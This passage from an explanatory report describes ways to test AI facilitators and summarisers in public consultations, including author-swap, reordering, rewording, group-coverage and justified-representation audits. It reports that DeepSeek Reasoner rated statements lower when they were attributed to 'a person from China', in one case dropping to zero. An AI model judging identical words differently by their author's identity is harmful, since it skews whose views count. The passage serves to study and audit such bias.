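| Swapped labels | Unequal treatment of the same words | Clues to identity in the wording |
| Shuffled order | An advantage for comments in certain positions | Bias that is the same in every order |
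| Reworded views | A penalty for dialect, bluntness or brevity | People who never took part |
| Group comparison | Groups that few people see or that the summary neglects | Groups that nobody identified |
| No facilitator | A shift in what groups decide | Whether the shift is an improvement |

**Swapped labels.** Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four language models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with different supposed authors, such as another AI model or a person from France. With no author named, each model's average agreement was above 90%, whichever model had written the statements.

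All four models agreed less with statements when the supposed author was "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, about six percentage points. On politics and international relations, its agreement fell by 24 points, compared with fewer than three for OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should accept the official position.

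These models are old and newer ones may do better, but the test is easy to repeat. The tester should use the consultation's own topic, because the effect varied by topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors. The obvious remedy is to remove names before the model reads the comments, though a comment like "I have had my shop here for 20 years" still identifies its writer as a trader.

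If the facilitator's output changes when a comment is attributed to someone else, that doesn't always show bias. A disabled resident's account of how far she can walk is better evidence than the same account from a neighbour. The clearest tests therefore use comments that are equally credible whoever wrote them. For example, a tester can check whether the facilitator treats predictions that closure will help trade and predictions that it will hurt trade equally, whichever side makes them.

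**Shuffled order.** *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that order had no meaningful effect on summaries, but it may matter for other models and tasks. This test needs the repeated runs from the first step as a baseline. If the model omits c1 from 3 of 20 summaries in the original order and 4 of 20 after shuffling, order probably isn't the cause, but the tester still knows that the model sometimes omits c1.

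**Reworded views.** *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) found that the length, style and distinctiveness of responses to a Canadian consultation each predicted how well official summaries covered them. The responses also differed in content, so a rewording test isolates style better. The tester could write c1 as a formal request, a blunt complaint and a sentence in the local dialect, then put one version at a time into otherwise identical input. Fluent speakers should check the dialect, since a language model may write a caricature.

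Some civility classifiers are biased against African-American English, which is a good reason to run this test. But the test can't show whether the facilitator neglects the subjects that dialect speakers tend to raise, and it covers other languages only if the tester includes them. Mahajan removed French responses before the analysis, so the study can't show how well the summaries served Canadians who wrote in French.

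### Comparing groups

To compare exposure, the tester can use the viewing log to count how many participants saw each group's comments. To compare representation, the tester checks how much of each group's opinion reaches the slate or summary.

The Canadian government's consultation on its AI strategy collected more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Officials used language models, with human review, to process them. Mahajan examined 5,253 usable sets of answers across two topics, education and trust. Each topic had an official summary of six sentences. Software scored each person's answers by how similar in meaning they were to the closest sentence in the summary.

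For comparison, Mahajan repeatedly replaced the summary with six randomly chosen participants' answers. The official summaries scored 9.1% and 8.0% below the average for these random substitutes. Some of the gap may be due to style, because participants' answers probably resemble one another more than they resemble official prose. Mahajan also notes that six random answers wouldn't make a coherent policy document.

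The differences between groups are more informative. Mahajan classed people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. About a sixth of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that line, so the overall exclusion rates of 17% and 15% mean little. But the excluded people were heavily concentrated:

| Group of similar answers | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
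| Workforce skills for a digital economy | 335 | 0% |
| Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40% |
| Criticism of how schools adopt technology | 173 | 79% |
| Distrust of technology and its oversight | 193 | 88% |

Style may also explain some of this, if supporters write more like officials than critics do. A convener who finds such a pattern should read a sample of the low-scoring answers and check whether the summary really omits their point. The choice of groups matters too, because in the street case, comparing residents with traders would not show how the summary treats the ten disabled residents.

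### Auditing a slate of questions

When participants have voted, anyone can check whether a slate satisfies justified representation (JR). *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) develops an audit for discussions without votes and applies it to deliberative polls, in which small groups propose questions for a panel of experts. The panel has time for only 5 to 15 questions, and a moderator normally chooses them.

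The audit works like this:

1. Link each participant to the question they proposed.
2. Have software measure how similar in meaning that question is to every other question, and treat the similarity as the participant's interest in each.
3. Score the slate for each participant by its most similar question.
4. For each proposed question, find the largest group that would be better served by it. There must be some cutoff such that every member's interest in the proposed question is above it and their interest in everything on the slate is at or below it.
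5. Divide the size of the largest such group by n/k, the number of participants per place.

The result is the slate's JR value. A value below 1 means the slate satisfies JR, and lower values mean it also protects smaller groups. In the street example, approvals can replace similarity. Upvoting's slate of five leaves out 35 traders who all approve of b1. There are 20 people per place, so the slate's JR value is 35/20, or 1.75. GreedyCC's slate of five leaves out ten people, which gives 0.5.

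Checking every cutoff separately takes a number of steps proportional to m × n², where m is the number of proposed questions. De and colleagues reduced this to m × n log n by sorting participants first, making it practical to compare many slates.

They audited 12 sessions from three events. Eight were from a 2023 discussion of electoral reform in the United States, and four were from international forums on AI held with Meta in 2023 and 2024. They compared the moderators' choices with random questions and with the output of two other methods. An optimisation program searched the participants' questions for the slate with the lowest JR value, and GPT-4o read all the questions and wrote new ones to summarise them. The table shows averages over the 12 sessions.

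| Method | Average JR value | Sessions with a value above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions (average of 100 slates) | 1.25 | 12 |
| Moderator | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o (average of 100 slates) | 0.82 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (best of 100 slates) | 0.44 | 0 |
| Optimisation | 0.37 | 0 |

The first session had 57 participants and eight places, or about seven people per place. With the moderator's slate, a group of six would have been better served by another question, while with the optimised slate no such group had more than three people. The moderators' worst result came in a 2023 session with 293 participants and 11 places, where about 60 people shared a neglected interest, although 27 would have been enough to claim a place. The moderators' slates did worse than the average random slate in three sessions.

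GPT-4o's average slate beat the moderator's in 10 of the 12 sessions. Its best slate beat the optimised one in three sessions, matched it in three and did worse in six, including all four larger sessions. The optimisation program can be too slow to use during a large event, but a language model can write a slate quickly.

The two best methods had an advantage because De and colleagues used the same score to select those methods' slates and to judge them. But when they optimised slates with one text-similarity model and audited them with another, every JR value stayed below 1. The moderators may also have had other aims, such as choosing questions that the experts could answer.

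A more serious limitation is that the similarity between two questions may not reflect a participant's interest in them. The scores capture meaning fairly well. In a test on Quora questions, pairs with the same meaning scored higher than pairs with different meanings about 87% of the time. But a participant may care more about someone else's question than about their own, and nobody asked these participants which questions they cared about. The audit also counts only people who proposed a question, so it can't detect the concern of a disabled resident who said nothing.

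Hafid and colleagues point out that a passing score doesn't mean the whole slate is balanced, because JR may constrain only a few of its places.

De and colleagues have added the audit to an online platform that groups in more than 50 countries have used. It also shows which participants' questions each AI-written question resembles, so a moderator can tell people how their questions contributed. Participants' original questions may still be easier to trust, because nobody has to check whether a model changed their meaning.

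### Comparing with no facilitator

A control group can reveal influence that other tests miss, as it did in the charity experiments. But a difference from the control group can be an improvement. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator reached the correct decision (33%), compared with 26 of 46 (57%) under each of two kinds of AI facilitation. The odds of a correct decision were 2.7 times as high with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.3.

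A tester can tell whether a facilitator helps a group or leans towards one option by using tasks with known answers and varying which option is right. Suppose option A is right in half the tasks and option B in the other half. A helpful facilitator increases correct decisions in both halves. One that leans towards A increases choices of A even when B is right. This test won't work for a pure conflict of interests, which has no right answer.

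The tester should also record what people discuss. The AI facilitator in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) mainly affected which information entered the discussion and had little effect on how groups used it. The researchers had told it not to recommend options. A facilitator can therefore follow that instruction and still influence a decision through the facts it asks about.

Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the tester should also look at the spread of decisions. The control group is an imperfect standard too, since confident speakers may dominate an unmoderated discussion.

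The biggest obstacle to testing is the number of groups required. By the formula Parisi and colleagues used to plan their experiment, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19 standard deviations requires about 260 groups, even if every group tries each condition, and they had only 225. A town with one meeting has to rely on tests that someone else has run, preferably on a similar task. Simulated participants are a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that groups of AI agents behave differently from human groups and don't reproduce how conflict develops.

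### Using AI as the judge

Several of these tests require judging hundreds of summaries, and a language model is the cheapest option. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared models' ratings with people's on its DeliberationBank dataset. For general-purpose models, the correlation never exceeded 0.4 on any of the four qualities rated. On how well a summary represented someone's opinion, the better models scored between 0.30 and 0.35. Averaged over all four qualities, the best general-purpose model reached only about 0.20, compared with 0.48 for the paper's own small model, which was trained for the task.

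These figures partly reflect disagreement between people. Only one person judged each combination of opinion and summary, and another person might have judged it differently, so even a perfect judge couldn't have reached 1. Averaging many ratings removes some of this noise. When the researchers ranked five summarising models by average score, the trained judge's ranking correlated with people's ranking at 0.70 overall and 0.60 on representation. But a random ranking of five models would reach 0.60 about one time in six.

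AI judges are useful for finding summaries that need a closer look, but people, including some whose views the summary may have missed, should make the final judgement. Apparent neutrality is an especially weak signal because a summary can sound even-handed and still leave someone out. The trained judge gave the 18 summarising models neutrality scores within about 0.02 of one another, although the models differed more in how well they represented people.

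### Rules that anyone can recompute

Tests show how a facilitator usually behaves, but a participant can't learn from them why her own comment disappeared. This is one reason Syed and colleagues would allow only published rules in a binding public process. They compare this requirement to the secret ballot, which people defend for reasons other than measuring opinion more accurately than open voting.

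A published rule makes it possible to resolve a dispute, because the problem must be a wrong vote count, a wrongly recorded link between comments, or the policy itself, which people can argue about openly. Syed and colleagues set seven criteria, each with a test.

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Determinism | Run the rule twice on the same data and get the same slate, including ties |
| Evidence locality | Change data outside a comment's stated neighbourhood and its score stays the same |
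| Author blindness | Exchange the authors' identities and the ranking stays the same |
| Semantic abstinence | Replace each comment's text with a code and the slate stays the same |
| Reproducibility | Reconstruct any past slate from the archive |
| Contestability | List the votes and links that add up to each score |
| Configurability | Let two participants choose different settings and get different slates, each correct |

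A rule that never reads the text can't penalise a dialect itself, but the people whose votes it counts still can.

Syed and colleagues propose a rule that meets all seven criteria. Participants endorse comments and can mark one comment as supporting or rebutting another. The score is

score = E + α × E_supported + β × E_rebutted

where E is the comment's own endorsements, and the other two terms are the endorsements of the comments it supports and rebuts. Each participant can choose α and β. If both are zero, the rule is upvoting, and c1 comes last. If β is ½ and c1 rebuts a1, its score rises from 18 to 45.5, enough to overtake the traders' comments unless they do the same. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't examined whether the rule disadvantages minorities.

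Two of the criteria, evidence locality and configurability, are too strict for some purposes. GreedyCC fails evidence locality because whether it selects a comment depends on which comments are already on the slate, yet anyone with the votes can recompute the result. Locality matters mainly for running the rule on participants' own devices, as the paper plans to do, because each device holds only part of the data. Configurability suits a personal reading list, but participants in a town meeting have to share one agenda.

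In simulated polls, typically with 1,000 software agents and up to 20 comments shown for each side, the rule's slates covered on average 81% of all the reasons that existed by the end of the poll. A selector that could read labels listing each comment's reasons covered 84%. That selector included every reason available at the time, so no opaque system could have beaten it on this measure. But the measure counts only reasons, so a language model would not score higher for clearer wording or for choosing arguments that a particular reader would understand.

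**Early and late voters.** Most of the missing coverage, about 16 percentage points, consisted of reasons that nobody had written yet when the person voted. Coverage varied about five times as much between voters in the same poll as average coverage varied between polls, largely because some people voted earlier than others. A selection rule can't show voters reasons that haven't been written, but a convener could collect arguments before voting opens or let early voters change their votes.

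Syed and colleagues also simulated groups that flood a poll with comments making the same points and link those comments to popular ones. When a quarter of voters did this, the share of reasons covered fell from about 82% to 22% if every link counted in full, but only to 37% if the rule weighted each link by the share of voters on that side who had made it. A random slate covered more overall, at 44%, but the weighted rule covered more in its first five comments, 32% compared with 19% for five random ones.

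The attackers couldn't defeat the weighting by backing one another's links. When they worked in teams of 50, with each team sharing one comment per side, coverage recovered to 76% because they posted far fewer comments. These results assume that the convener has verified everyone's identity.

### Judging an opaque mediator by its results

The case against requiring published rules is that publishing a bad rule doesn't make it better. Publishing the upvoting formula, for example, would not help the disabled residents. Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about how it works and still undermine deliberation. They want developers to evaluate AI systems by whether discussion becomes better informed and more representative.

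Conveners already rely on human facilitators whose choices nobody can recompute. GPT-4o's average slate represented participants better than the moderators' slates in most of the sessions that De and colleagues audited. AI facilitation also helped groups reach correct decisions. A convener who rejects these systems as opaque but keeps an equally opaque human moderator might leave more people out.

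But someone has to choose which results count, because participants' satisfaction, agreement, accuracy and the JR value can each favour a different system. Good results can also go out of date when a company updates its model. And a person whose comment disappeared can't tell from a good average whether the system is biased against her side or made a random mistake.

A convener can combine the two approaches by letting an opaque system propose a slate and then publishing a check that anyone can repeat. Suppose an AI proposes ten comments for the street and leaves out c1. The approval matrix would show ten people who all approve of c1 and of nothing on the slate. That is just enough people for a guaranteed place, so the disabled residents could demand it without finding out why the model left them out.
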